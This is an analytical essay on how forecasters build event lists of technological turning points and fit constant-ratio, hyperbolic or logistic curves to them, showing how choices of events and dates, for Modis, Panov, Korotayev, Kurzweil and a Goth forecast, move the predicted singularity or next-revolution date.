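# How the choice of events shapes trends fitted to the history of transformative technologies

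## Event lists, intervals and trend curves

Several forecasts of the long-run future start from a list of turning points, such as the control of fire, agriculture, the printing press and the steam engine. The forecaster measures the time between successive turning points, finds that the gaps have shrunk, fits a curve to them and extends it past the present. Depending on the list and the curve, this produces a date for the next great change, or a date at which great changes would follow one another without pause. The method is relevant to forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many of the dates fall in the first half of the twenty-first century, and one of the method's main users now counts AI as the latest turning point on his list.

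The method starts from the common impression that transformative technologies have arrived at shorter and shorter intervals. The timeline in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago, and the controlled use of fire follows 2.4 million years later. Agriculture, writing and the wheel come several thousand years apart. The Moon landing comes 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Turning that impression into a forecast takes four steps.

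1. Compile an event list, a dated set of innovations or transitions that the compiler treats as comparable in importance.
2. Take the intervals, the times between one event on the list and the next.
3. Fit a curve to the intervals, or to the event rate, which is one divided by the interval.
4. Extend the curve and read off the dates of future events.

The first step depends heavily on the events being comparable in importance. If a list held only the largest changes of the Stone Age but every minor invention of the twentieth century, its intervals would shrink toward the present regardless of the actual pace of change. In the second step, a list of 28 events gives only 27 intervals, because nobody knows how long after the newest event the next one will come.

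### Who has used it

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecasting consultant, produced the fullest early version in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He merged 302 dates from thirteen sources into 28 "canonical milestones" running from the Big Bang to the Internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and he defined importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next event. Together, these imply that an event followed by a shorter interval added more complexity, so his "complexity" is proportional to the event rate. The latest of his several updates, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only the human part, with 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. The Internet milestone's value depends on the interval between it and AI, so his decisions to include AI and date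 it to 2023 determine the last point on his graph.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought such graphs to a much larger audience in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One graph plots the time from each of Modis's milestones to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. These graphs and other trends led him to expect a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, around 2045.

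*Scaling law of the biological evolution and the hypothesis of the self-consistent* (Panov, 2005) lists 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950. Alexander Panov, a physicist working in Moscow without knowledge of Modis, found that the intervals between them came close to a geometric progression. He mainly wanted to run the progression backwards to estimate how long chemistry took to produce life, and he warned against using it for any serious prediction of the far future.

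Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed both lists. He replaced the intervals between events with rates, a step he credits to Panov, and fitted a hyperbola. He interprets the curve's singularity date as a turning point after which change slows down, rather than an explosion.

The economist Robin Hanson does something similar in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), but he fits his curves to estimates of world output, so he needs no list of events.

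### Constant ratios and the singularity date

An invented history with events in the years 500, 1300, 1700, 1900 and 2000 shows how the curves work. The intervals between events are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. They follow a constant-ratio trend, in which each interval is the same fraction r of the one before, and here r = 1/2.

To extend the trend, keep halving. The next interval is 50 years, which puts the sixth event in 2050. The seventh comes in 2075, the eighth in the middle of 2087, and so on without end. Yet the dates never get past 2100. Call the next interval d and the sum of all remaining intervals S:

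S = d + rd + r²d + r³d + …

Multiplying both sides by r gives the same series without its first term, so S − rS = d, and therefore

S = d/(1 − r).

In the example, S is 50/(1 − 1/2), or 100 years. Counting from the last event in 2000 gives a singularity date, t*, of 2100. The singularity date is the finite date at which a fitted trend implies infinitely many events.

A finite date exists only if r is below 1. If r equals 1, events continue at a steady pace for ever, and if r is above 1, they spread out. When r is below 1, the date is quite sensitive to its value. If the last interval is still 100 years and r is 0.4, the next interval is 40 years, all the future intervals add up to about 67 years, and the singularity date is 2067. If r is 0.6, the date is 2150.

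### The same pattern as a hyperbola

Korotayev works with rates. A hyperbolic trend is one in which the event rate at time t is

rate = C/(t* − t),

where C is a constant. As t approaches t* the denominator shrinks towards zero and the rate grows without limit.

This looks like a different claim from the constant-ratio trend, but it describes the same events. Take any event in a constant-ratio trend and let I be the interval that begins there. By the sum above, the time left until t* is I/(1 − r). Turned round, I = (1 − r)(t* − t). The rate is 1/I, so

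rate = [1/(1 − r)]/(t* − t),

which is a hyperbola with C = 1/(1 − r). In the example C is 2. The year 500 lies 1,600 years before 2100, and 2/1,600 is one event per 800 years, as it should be. In 1900, with 200 years to go, the formula gives one event per century.

The derivation puts each rate at the start of its interval, as Korotayev does. Putting it at the end would give C = 1 in the example and leave t* at 2100. Either way, the rate rises tenfold whenever the time remaining until t* falls to a tenth, which is how Korotayev explains the formula in plain terms.

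Writers often call the pattern "exponential", which causes some confusion. Modis plots his milestones against their number on the list (first, second, third), and on that axis a constant ratio r makes the rate grow exponentially, because the rate multiplies by 1/r at every step. Against calendar years, the same events trace a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas a quantity that doubles every 50 years keeps growing without ever becoming infinite. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for attaching the word "exponential" to a graph whose curve has a true singularity.

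### The logistic alternative

In a logistic trend the cumulative total follows an S-curve, so the rate rises, peaks and falls. Modis prefers this curve. With x for an event's number on the list, the running total is

f(x) = M/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

and the rate at each event is

f′(x) = Mk/[(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(k(x − x₀)))].

M is the ceiling that the total approaches, k sets the steepness, and x₀ marks the peak of the rate.

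When x is far below x₀, the term e^(k(x − x₀)) is close to zero and the term e^(−k(x − x₀)) is very large. The rate is then almost exactly Mk·e^(k(x − x₀)), which grows by a factor of e^k from one event to the next. This is a constant-ratio trend with r = e^(−k). At this stage the ceiling M affects only the overall scale, and the early data don't show where the peak will be. Even at the peak, the logistic rate is a quarter of what the constant-ratio trend would give.

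The invented history shows how little evidence there is for choosing between continued halving and a logistic trend. The middle column below continues the halving. The right-hand column follows a logistic trend with k = 0.69 (which makes r = 1/2 early on), M = 0.24 and the peak at the eighth event. The two columns are aligned to agree in the year 2000.

| Event | Constant-ratio trend | Logistic trend |
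|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 511 |
| 2 | 1300 | 1291 |
| 3 | 1700 | 1687 |
| 4 | 1900 | 1892 |
| 5 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 6 | 2050 | 2061 |
| 7 | 2075 | 2098 |
| 8 | 2088 | 2125 |
| 9 | 2094 | 2149 |
| 10 | 2097 | 2176 |
| 11 | 2098 | 2214 |

Over fifteen centuries of "history", the columns never differ by more than 13 years. No historian could date a transition that precisely, and Panov thinks his own dates could safely move by up to 30% of their distance from the present. After 2000 the columns diverge. One has infinitely many events before 2100, while in the other the shortest interval, 24 years, begins in 2125 and later intervals grow longer.

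Real lists behave similarly. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) compared an exponential and a logistic fit and found that they described his data about equally well except at the most recent point. In his 2025 list, the trend departs from an exponential only from the Renaissance onwards. The choice between a coming singularity and a slowdown therefore depends on the last few events, whose lasting importance is the hardest to judge.

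### Logarithmic scales

Panov's list runs from four billion years ago to 1950, a range too wide for an ordinary axis to show both ends clearly. Our World in Data drew its own, much shorter timeline to an even scale and found most of the line almost empty, with the events crowded into one corner. On a one-metre line covering the 3.4 million years since the first stone tools, everything since the beginnings of agriculture would fit into the last three or four millimetres.

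A logarithmic scale avoids this problem by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10 years to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 1 million to 10 million. The base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. The intervals in the invented history, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, have logarithms of about 2.9, 2.6, 2.3 and 2.0. These fall by 0.3 each time, so a constant-ratio trend becomes a straight line when the forecaster plots the logarithm of the interval against the event's number. Panov's main graph is of this kind, with the logarithm of the time remaining until t* on the vertical axis. A hyperbola becomes a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, with the rate plotted against the time remaining.

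A logarithmic scale can make large dating errors look small. Dating an event wrongly by a factor of two moves its point by 0.3 on the scale, whether the error is a billion years or ten. The scale also has no zero, so the forecaster has to count back from some chosen date. Modis counts from 2000. Hanson uses 2050 and calls the date "somewhat arbitrary", while Panov and Korotayev count from t* itself, which they pick to make the fit as good as possible. The choice doesn't matter for the Stone Age, but it matters a great deal for recent events. An event in 1995 lies 5 years before 2000 and 55 years before 2050, a difference of more than a factor of ten.

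### R²

Forecasters who fit a curve usually report how closely the points follow it, and most of them use R². R² is 1 minus a ratio of two sums. The numerator is the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the curve, and the denominator is the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to their average. A curve that passes through every point scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. People often describe R² as the share of the variation that the curve accounts for.

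A high R² does not show that the forecaster has chosen the right curve. The first five dates in the logistic column of the table come from a history with no singularity, and the intervals between them are about 780, 396, 204 and 108 years. The best-fitting straight line through the logarithms of these intervals has an R² of 0.9998, and it gives r as 0.52 and a singularity date of about 2115.

### Does the forecast survive changes to the list?

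The five dates in the example were given, but real compilers have to choose their events and date them. They have to decide whether the printing press, the voyages to the New World and the scientific method are one event, as on Modis's list, or three. Regrouping means merging several listed events into one, or splitting one into several, while the history stays the same. It changes the intervals directly. Compilers also need a dating rule, a convention for dating each event, such as by first invention, wide use or the end of the transition.

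Korotayev has reason to hope that such choices matter little. He had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov selected and dated their milestones, and began to take their lists seriously only when he found that the two, compiled from entirely different sources, gave nearly the same hyperbola. If he is right, a third compiler who used the same history books but selected and dated events differently should arrive at a similar singularity date. If small, defensible changes to a list can move that date by a century or eliminate it, the forecast depends at least as much on the compiler as on the history.

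## A forecast from three events and its alternatives

The effect of such choices is easiest to see with only three events, because the whole forecast fits on one line. In a 2023 note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The next technological revolution could come this century*, Aidan Goth made such a forecast from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, the Neolithic Revolution (the change from foraging to farming) and the Industrial Revolution.

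Goth was responding to people who think this century is overwhelmingly unlikely to be the most important in history. He wanted a rough prior for a technological revolution this century, meaning the probability a forecaster starts from before looking at more specific evidence. He treats whether such a revolution will happen as roughly the same question as whether this century is the most important, though he grants that the two differ.

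### The calculation

Goth dates the origin of *Homo sapiens* to 3,000 centuries ago, the start of the Neolithic Revolution to 100 to 120 centuries ago, and the Industrial Revolution to 2 centuries ago. The interval before farming is then about 2,900 centuries. He uses 88 centuries for the interval between farming and industry, the midpoint of a range of 78 to 98 centuries that he measures from the end of the Neolithic Revolution in the region where it began.

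He then assumes a constant-ratio trend, here with r = 88/2,900, or about 0.03. If w₁ is the older interval and w₂ the newer one, the rule is

next interval = w₂ × (w₂/w₁) = w₂²/w₁.

With Goth's numbers, 88²/2,900 is about 2.7 centuries. Two of those centuries have already passed, so the next revolution should come about 70 years after he wrote, around 2090. He writes, "So we're almost due a revolutionary technology!" and adds in brackets that this is according to a simple calculation.

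Goth applies the same rule to how long a revolution lasts. The Neolithic Revolution took about 2,000 years in a given place and the Industrial Revolution about 80 years in Britain, so the next should take 80²/2,000, or about 3 years. He says he did not research the 2,000-year figure thoroughly. If the true figure were 200, the next revolution would take about 30 years, which he considers "not a huge difference". But the difference is tenfold, and would give a society decades rather than years to adjust.

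Archaeologists have defended both lengths. *Molecular Evidence for Two Domestication Events in the Pea Crop* describes a dispute between those who think people in a small part of Turkey and Syria domesticated the Near Eastern crops within hundreds of years and those who see a slow process in many places at once. *Between domestication and civilization*, a study of early farming and the first cities, supports the longer figure, giving 2,000 to 3,000 years for the domestication of cereals in both West Asia and China.

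The length of the Industrial Revolution matters more, because the formula squares it. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, an article that divides history into three "production revolutions", dates the industrial one from 1430 to 1830. Using those 400 years instead of 80 would raise the forecast length of the next revolution to 80 years. The article also gives the agrarian revolution a longer span, 6,500 years, and using both of its figures makes the forecast about 25 years.

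Goth calls the note quickly written and the shared shrinking factor a "non-obvious assumption". He says these priors "probably aren't actually useful for forecasting" because other evidence should overwhelm them. He claims only that the historical record is consistent with a revolution this century that takes just a few years. That is much weaker than a forecast of 2090, and most of the problems below count more against the date than against this claim.

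He also applies the rule only once, which is wise. A second application puts another revolution about 8 years after the one in 2090, and a third puts the next about three months after that. The dates converge on a singularity in about 2098. Changes three months apart would not count as revolutions on the scale of farming, so the rule has to break down very soon after the one step Goth takes.

### How errors in the intervals move the date

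Because the formula squares w₂ and divides by w₁, an error in w₂ changes the next interval roughly twice as much as the same percentage error in w₁, and in the opposite direction. Raising w₂ by 10% lengthens the next interval by 21%, and lowering it by 10% shortens the next interval by 19%. Raising w₁ by 10% shortens the next interval by about 9%, and lowering it by 10% lengthens the next interval by about 11%.

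These percentages apply to the whole 267-year interval from the Industrial Revolution to the next revolution. Because 200 of those years have already passed, the time remaining changes by a much larger percentage. If w₂ is 10% longer, the forecast date moves from about 2090 to 2146, and if w₂ is 10% shorter, it moves to 2039. Each century of error in the date of the Neolithic Revolution shifts the forecast by about six years.

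The calculation can also run backwards, from the date of the next revolution to w₂. With w₁ at 2,900 centuries, the next revolution falls between 2023 and 2100 only if w₂ is between about 76 and 90 centuries. A shorter w₂ would put the revolution before 2023, and a longer one would put it after 2100. Goth's value of 88 centuries is just inside the upper limit.

Goth's 2,900 centuries end when the Neolithic Revolution starts, and his 88 centuries begin when it ends, so the intervals cover only the quiet periods between revolutions. That is a sensible rule, but it requires the next interval to begin at the *end* of the Industrial Revolution. Goth counts from 2 centuries ago, which he describes as its start. If it began then and took 80 years, his 267 years end around 2170. With more conventional dates for Britain, roughly 1760 to 1840, they end shortly after 2100. Measuring from the start of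 each revolution to the start of the next is just as sensible, and it makes w₂ at least 98 centuries, which gives a date around 2154. A consistent calculation therefore tends to give a date outside the century in the note's title, though in one case only narrowly.

### Other datings and other lists

The table below applies w₂²/w₁ to several alternatives. Only the result in the top row comes from Goth's note; the others are recalculations. The rows on the Neolithic use his alternative dates. The rows below them measure each interval from the start of one event to the start of the next, with farming starting 10,000 years ago. Where a row adds a fourth event, the formula uses the two most recent intervals.

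| List or dating | w₁ (centuries) | w₂ (centuries) | Next interval (years) | Next revolution, counted from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goth's calculation | 2,900 | 88 | 267 | 67 years ahead |
| Neolithic ends in its first region 8,000 years ago | 2,900 | 78 | 210 | 10 years ahead |
| Neolithic ends worldwide 6,000 years ago | 2,900 | 58 | 116 | 84 years overdue |
| Neolithic starts 10,000 years ago | 2,900 | 98 | 331 | 131 years ahead |
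| Neolithic starts 12,000 years ago | 2,880 | 118 | 483 | 283 years ahead |
| List begins with the genus *Homo*, 2.8 million years ago | 27,900 | 98 | 34 | 166 years overdue |
| List begins 50,000 years ago | 400 | 98 | 2,400 | 2,200 years ahead |
| Electrification added, 70 years after steam | 98 | 0.7 | 0.5 | about 130 years overdue |
| Cities and writing added, 5,200 years ago | 48 | 50 | 5,200 | 5,000 years ahead |

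Some of these changes are much easier to defend than others.

**The date of farming.** Comparing the worldwide end of the Neolithic with the Industrial Revolution in Britain is strained, because it mixes a worldwide date with a local one. Goth himself argues, when he discusses durations, that the right comparison is with the place where a revolution first happens, because the question is when the next one will happen anywhere. A date of 6,000 years ago roughly matches when people in China finished domesticating cereals. *Between domestication and civilization* puts that at 4500–4000 BC, and at 7500–7000 BC in West Asia. Goth's 88 centuries imply almost exactly the later end of the West Asian range, so his central figure is a good one if the end of domestication is the right event to use.

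The earlier dates look better if the start of farming is what counts. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, puts the earliest cereals with visible signs of domestication at 12,000 to 11,000 years ago. It adds that people were cultivating wild cereals before then, though it is hard to say when they began. The 12,000-year row is therefore quite reasonable, and it forecasts a revolution around 2306. Both that row and Goth's are consistent with the same facts about early farming.

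The date chosen for the starting event, the origin of *Homo sapiens*, makes little difference to the forecast. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* dates the origin to about 300,000 years ago, while the oldest known fossils are about 315,000 years old, according to Reuters' *Fossils Found in Morocco May Be Close Homo Sapiens Ancestor* (2026). Using the older date makes the forecast for the next revolution about 16 years earlier in the start-to-start version.

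What the starting event is supposed to represent matters much more. Goth's series starts with the origin of a species, which isn't a technological revolution, and includes only two revolutions after it. His w₁ therefore measures how long a species existed before its first revolution, while w₂ measures the time between two revolutions. It isn't obvious that these intervals belong in one series, or which population the series should start with. The Reuters article is mainly about 773,000-year-old fossils from Casablanca, which may come from a population close to the common ancestors of *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and Denisovans. If the series starts with those fossils, the next interval is 126 years and the revolution is 74 years overdue.

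Starting with the genus *Homo* is hard to defend. Its earliest members had much smaller brains than ours, and a list that covers 2.8 million years of toolmaking should probably include stone-tool industries and the control of fire as well. Starting 50,000 years ago is easier to defend, on the view that the history should start when people began to behave in recognisably modern ways. Modis lists rock art and the settlement of Australia as a milestone about 46,000 years ago. Both Panov and *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* place an Upper Palaeolithic revolution, a burst of new tools and culture, 40,000 years ago. Starting there puts the next revolution more than two thousand years away.

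**Electrification.** This is a strained addition to the list, although historians have good reasons to separate electricity from steam, since electric motors changed how factories worked and electric power reached homes. If electrification counts separately from steam, then the plough, bronze and iron should presumably count separately from farming. Panov puts steam and electricity into one revolution, dated 1830. The resulting forecast is also clearly false, since it predicts another change of the same size within six months of electrification. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all three intervals, rather than using only the latest two, gives about 1.4 years, which is still too short.

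**Cities and writing.** Adding an event for cities and writing is the most awkward alternative for Goth, because the addition is reasonable. Panov lists an urban revolution between farming and the empires of antiquity. Modis merges the first cities with agriculture but lists a later milestone for writing, the wheel and bronze. A single event about 5,200 years ago divides the time between farming and industry into intervals of 4,800 and 5,000 years. The intervals no longer shrink, r is slightly above 1, and there is no singularity date.

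Goth could reply that cities and writing changed human life less than farming or industry did. He may be right, but he would then need a measure of importance that includes farming and industry and excludes cities, and his note doesn't include one. Modis and Panov avoid the problem by adding several more events between writing and steam, so that the intervals shorten again, but the forecast then depends on which events they add.

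### Why two intervals cannot test the assumption

Three events give two intervals, which give only one ratio. Any two intervals fit some constant ratio perfectly, with an R² of exactly 1, so the fit is no evidence for the trend. Goth recognises the problem and says that two revolutions are too few even to "eye-ball" whether the assumption roughly holds.

Other rules fit the same intervals perfectly but give different forecasts. For example, the nth interval could be 2,900/nᵃ centuries long. For the second interval to be 88 centuries, a must be about 5.04. The third interval is then about 11.4 centuries, which puts the next revolution around the year 2960 instead of 2090. The intervals keep shrinking under this rule too, but by a smaller factor each time. The three dates give no reason to choose Goth's rule over this one. He prefers a constant factor because it is the simplest assumption.

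A third interval would provide a first, weak test. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* supplies one, because it counts a "cybernetic" revolution, based on information technology and self-regulating systems, from the 1950s. Its hunter-gatherer era begins 40,000 years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry in 1430, so the intervals before the cybernetic revolution are 30,000 and 9,430 years. From these, Goth's rule predicts an interval of about 2,960 years, which would put the next revolution near the year 4400. The article has it arriving after about 525 years. Each interval should have been 31% of the one before, but the last was under 6%. (The article fits its own curve to the shorter phases within each era, so this failure doesn't count directly against that curve.)

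Goth's dates do better on the same test. If computing began a revolution in 1950, it came about 127 years after his date for the Industrial Revolution, roughly half the 267 years that his rule predicts. That is a respectable error for a method this crude. But the revolution he expects around 2090 would then have already happened, so his forecast is still open only if computing is left off the list. If computing is included, extrapolating from the two latest intervals puts another revolution within two years of 1950.

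With so little data, the case for a constant ratio depends on having some other reason to expect one. A commenter pointed out that Hanson had made a similar argument. His forecast also assumes that a new transition will resemble the old ones, as the passage quoted in *a note on historical economic growth* makes explicit. Goth suggests that revolutions might arrive as a Poisson process in human-years, with a growing population getting through the required number of human-years faster each time. That would explain why the intervals shrink, but it doesn't fit well with his remark that a revolution is "almost due", because in a Poisson process with a known rate, the expected number of human-years until the next event doesn't depend on how many have passed since the last one.

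## Choosing, weighing and dating the events

Goth had to choose only three events. Modis, Panov and Kurzweil used much longer lists, in which one doubtful entry matters less. But a longer list also involves many more choices, and people with no forecast in mind made a good share of those choices.

### The lists behind Modis's milestones

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for outside sources. From then on, his criterion for including an event was that another investigator had singled it out. He ended up with twelve outside lists and one of his own. He counted 302 dates in them, but the lists in his appendix add up to 283.

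The sources of the outside lists include an encyclopedia, a museum, a symposium on the history of life, two physicists writing about the early universe and several books on human fossils. Only one outside contributor, the biochemist Paul Boyer, answered Modis's question of which 25 milestones in the evolution of the universe were the most significant. Most of the others were compiling chronologies of life or of human ancestors, so their lists include little technology. Six of the thirteen lists include none. Agriculture appears on two, Carl Sagan's and Modis's own, and printing, the steam engine and electricity appear only on Modis's.

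Modis says he added his own list partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century. His list is the only source for the milestones of 50 and 5 years ago. He normally estimated the error of a date from the spread between authors, but with only one source for these two, he "arbitrarily" used the average error of the other milestones. The thirteen sources therefore corroborate each other on early life and human origins, but the recent events, which determine whether the fitted trend leads to a singularity or a slowdown, come almost entirely from Modis.

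Kurzweil's graph of fifteen lists adds little independent support because it mostly reuses Modis's material. Twelve are Modis's outside lists and two are by Modis himself. The last, by Richard Coren, goes straight from printing to digital electronics, omitting steam and electricity. When Modis fitted a logistic trend to Coren's list, the rate of change peaked around 1860, compared with 1990 for Modis's own milestones. He called this "exceptionally good agreement" but also fortuitous, although the 130-year gap is longer than any of the last three intervals on his own list.

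Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" squeezes the history of the universe into a single year, and Modis himself suspected that Sagan was filling the calendar's time slots one by one. The dates support this. If 15 billion years make one year, a day is about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. Sagan has 14 entries between 570 million and 41 million years ago, spaced 38 to 50 million years apart, or roughly one a day. He has 11 entries from the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer to the present, spaced 400 or 500 years apart, or one a second. Those two stretches make up more than half the list, and neither shows any acceleration. The intervals shrink before the first stretch, from billions of years to 50 million, and again between the two, as Sagan moves from days to seconds.

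Modis kept Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list and his own list for his 2025 study. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. After seeing his list, two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. This gave him 128 dates. He calls 56 of them "major" because they occur at least twice.

The compilers weren't independent, which makes counting mentions a less reliable way to find a consensus. The scientists were reacting to a finished list, and ChatGPT's training text very likely included popular timelines such as Sagan's, so a second mention of an event may just reflect the first.

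### Six technologies in four lists

The table compares four lists on the same six technologies, with all dates converted to calendar years. The 2002 column uses Modis's merged milestones, which Korotayev reprints alongside Panov's list.

| Technology | Sagan | Modis, 2002 | Panov | Modis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 17,000 BC; first cities separate | 9000 BC | 10,000–7000 BC | 8100 BC, with first cities |
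| Writing | Alphabet, 2300 BC | 2900 BC, with the wheel and first empires | 4000–3000 BC, with first states | 2650 BC, with the wheel and bronze |
| Printing | Not named; Renaissance, 1500 | 1461, with the New World and scientific method | 1450–1550, with early manufacturing | 1458, with gunpowder and the New World |
| Steam | Part of "science and technology", present day | 1775, with the French and American revolutions | 1830–1840, with electricity | 1769, with the same revolutions |
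| Electricity | As for steam | 1900, with cars and aircraft | As for steam | 1896, with cars, aircraft and the First World War |
| Computing | As for steam | Transistor, 1950; Internet, 1995 | 1950 | Transistor, 1951; Internet, 1995; AI, 2023 |

The level of detail varies most in the last 250 years. Modis counts steam as one event, while Panov combines it with electricity. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) reproduces a list of five technological transformations since 1770 in which steam accounts for two: the switch from water power to coal, and then the spread of steam to textiles and railways. Historians could defend any of these choices, and each gives different intervals between events.

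The table also bears on Korotayev's main reason for trusting the lists, which is that Modis and Panov compiled them independently. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists publishing in Russia. Korotayev finds little resemblance between the two lists for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago.

From agriculture onwards, however, the two lists are nearly the same. All seven of Panov's transitions from then on have a counterpart in Modis's 2002 milestones: farming, the first states, the age of Buddha and the Greeks, the fall of Rome, the Renaissance, industry and 1950. Panov also has an event in 1991, close to Modis's Internet milestone, that he doesn't plot but uses to work out the rate for 1950. Modis's only extra milestone is the one for 1900.

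The most likely explanation is that both men learned the same European division of history into ancient, medieval and modern. The fall of Rome was hardly a turning point for China or the Americas. Two compilers who use different sources are still not independent if those sources divide history in the same way. This weakens Korotayev's argument most for recent millennia, where the singularity date is most sensitive to the choice of events.

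The starting event matters less on a long list than it did for Goth. Modis's 2002 study starts with the Big Bang and his 2025 study with fire, while Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's *Economic Transformations* covers the last 10,000 years. On Modis's 2025 list, each interval from fire onwards is on average 0.45 times as long as the one before it, and extending this trend from 2023 gives a singularity date of 2046. Starting with agriculture instead raises the ratio to 0.52 and moves the date to 2053, so Modis is right that his early milestones have little influence on the forecast.

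They do influence some of his grander conclusions. In 2002 he argued that because the logistic curve is symmetrical and we are now at its midpoint, the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years. If the curve started with fire, the same argument would give the human system another 700,000 years.

### A criterion from economics

Economists have a criterion that depends less on anyone's sense of history. A general purpose technology is one that much of the economy comes to use and that makes many other inventions possible. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six characteristics:

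- It develops together with the technologies that support it, as computers help engineers design better chips.
- It enables further inventions, as electricity enabled the computer.
- Some of the technologies linked to it transform the economy, and often society and politics too.
- It has no close substitutes.
- It has many uses, or a single use that most of the economy needs.
- It starts out crude and improves.

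One critic's counterexample, the felt-tipped pen, fails because the pen has plenty of substitutes. Hydrogen fuel cells have much of the potential, but nobody has made them efficient enough for wide adoption.

Bekar and colleagues leave productivity growth off the list so that researchers can investigate whether it results from these technologies. An event list built this way would have a similar advantage, because technologies would qualify by their characteristics, regardless of the length of the interval after them. Printing, steam, electricity, computers and the Internet could each have an entry, while Buddha and the fall of Rome would be left out.

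The criterion doesn't determine how long the list should be. Some scholars accept only two or three general purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, while others find "a handful" in every historical period. Bekar and colleagues prefer the longer list and admit that the difference between these technologies and others is "a matter of degree". They also want to study how overlapping technologies interact. That makes sense in a theory of growth, but if electricity and the internal combustion engine develop side by side for decades, the interval between them means very little.

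### Are the events equally important?

Modis's complexity figures depend on his formula, importance = complexity × duration. If I is the importance of every milestone and ΔT the interval after it, the complexity it adds is

ΔC = I/ΔT.

Only the intervals between events, ΔT, come from the historical record. Modis assumes that importance, I, is constant and calculates the change in complexity, ΔC, from the other two. Any sequence of dates will satisfy the formula, so the dates can't show that the assumption is wrong. Testing it would require a measure of importance or complexity that doesn't use the intervals, and Modis has no such measure.

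The results are strange for particular events. On the 2025 list, the milestone for agriculture and the first cities is followed by an interval of 5,422 years, and the Internet milestone by one of 28 years. The Internet milestone, which includes the sequencing of the human genome, therefore counts as adding about 190 times as much complexity as agriculture and cities, and almost 6,000 times as much as the emergence of *Homo sapiens* and spoken language. Modis had expected AI by 2033, which would have made the Internet's interval 38 years. Because he dates AI to 2023, the Internet's contribution is 36% higher than it would have been, although nothing about the Internet itself is different.

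Modis defends the assumption by saying that he uses only the most important milestones, which are "by definition milestones of comparable importance". He cites Pareto's rule, that 20% of the items account for 80% of the total. But if the rule also holds among the top milestones, as it does in a Pareto distribution, their importance is not comparable. Out of 25 top milestones, five would account for 80% of the importance, making them on average 16 times as important as the other twenty.

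Modis's treatment of the different lists is also hard to reconcile with the assumption. When one author has more milestones than another for the same period, Modis reasons that the first author's milestones must be less important, and he rescales the lists so that both add the same complexity over that period. That seems right. But Modis treats the milestones within a single list as equally important, so if it has more for the twentieth century than for the fifteenth, he concludes that change has sped up. The list's author could just as well have used a lower threshold for recent events, and people do remember more of the recent past.

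This matters more for the recent milestones than for the list as a whole. If importance varied at random by a factor of two or three, the long-run trend would still be clear, because the intervals shrink from 433,000 years to 28. A steady decline in importance would distort the trend more, but it would have to be about 15,000-fold to explain all of it, which is hard to believe. Since the Renaissance, though, the intervals have shrunk only from 311 years to 28. If the Internet milestone is one-eleventh as important as the Renaissance one, the two added the same complexity and there has been no net acceleration between them. That ratio is not far-fetched, and Modis says his six most recent milestones heavily influence the forecast.

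The grantmaker Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which provides the kind of independent comparison that Modis lacks. These measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Scientific Revolution, the world wars or the later "industrial revolutions" of electricity and computing. Modis counts all of these events as parts of equally important milestones. The charts are evidence against treating the last 500 years as a series of equal steps, although they don't show how much complexity each event added.

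Modis concedes some of this. He warns that his statistical confidence levels leave out the error from assuming that the milestones are equally important, and in his 2025 paper he describes some milestones as "obviously more important than others".

### Choosing a dating rule

Archaeologists usually date a technology by its earliest secure trace. The Our World in Data timeline does this for stone tools, using cut marks on two fossil bones from Ethiopia, and for fire, using burnt bone and ash about a million years old from a South African cave. Such dates can move back when someone finds an older trace. The dates in Modis's thirteen sources range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago for fire, and from 5,000 years ago or less to 40,000 for writing. The oldest date for writing presumably refers to marks that other authors would call art or "protowriting".

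In his 2025 list, Modis dates each event to when society began to feel its impact significantly. This is a sensible rule for comparing technologies, but he applies it inconsistently. He dates the sequencing of the human genome to 1995, although scientists didn't announce even a first draft until 2000. His 2023 milestone includes social media as well as AI, but billions of people were using social media well before then.

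Dating an event by its impact can also move it by decades. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity only after 1830 because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Modis's 2002 milestones put the Renaissance in 1461, steam in 1775 and modern physics in 1900, so the intervals are 314 and 125 years. Goth's rule then puts the next milestone 125²/314, or 50, years later, in 1950, which is also Modis's date. Moving steam to 1830 changes the intervals to 369 and 70 years, and the rule then puts the next milestone in 1913.

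Much of that change comes from using two different rules to date the events. A forecaster who dates steam by its effect on productivity should date electricity, cars and aircraft the same way. If that moved the 1900 milestone to 1920, say, the forecast would be 1942.

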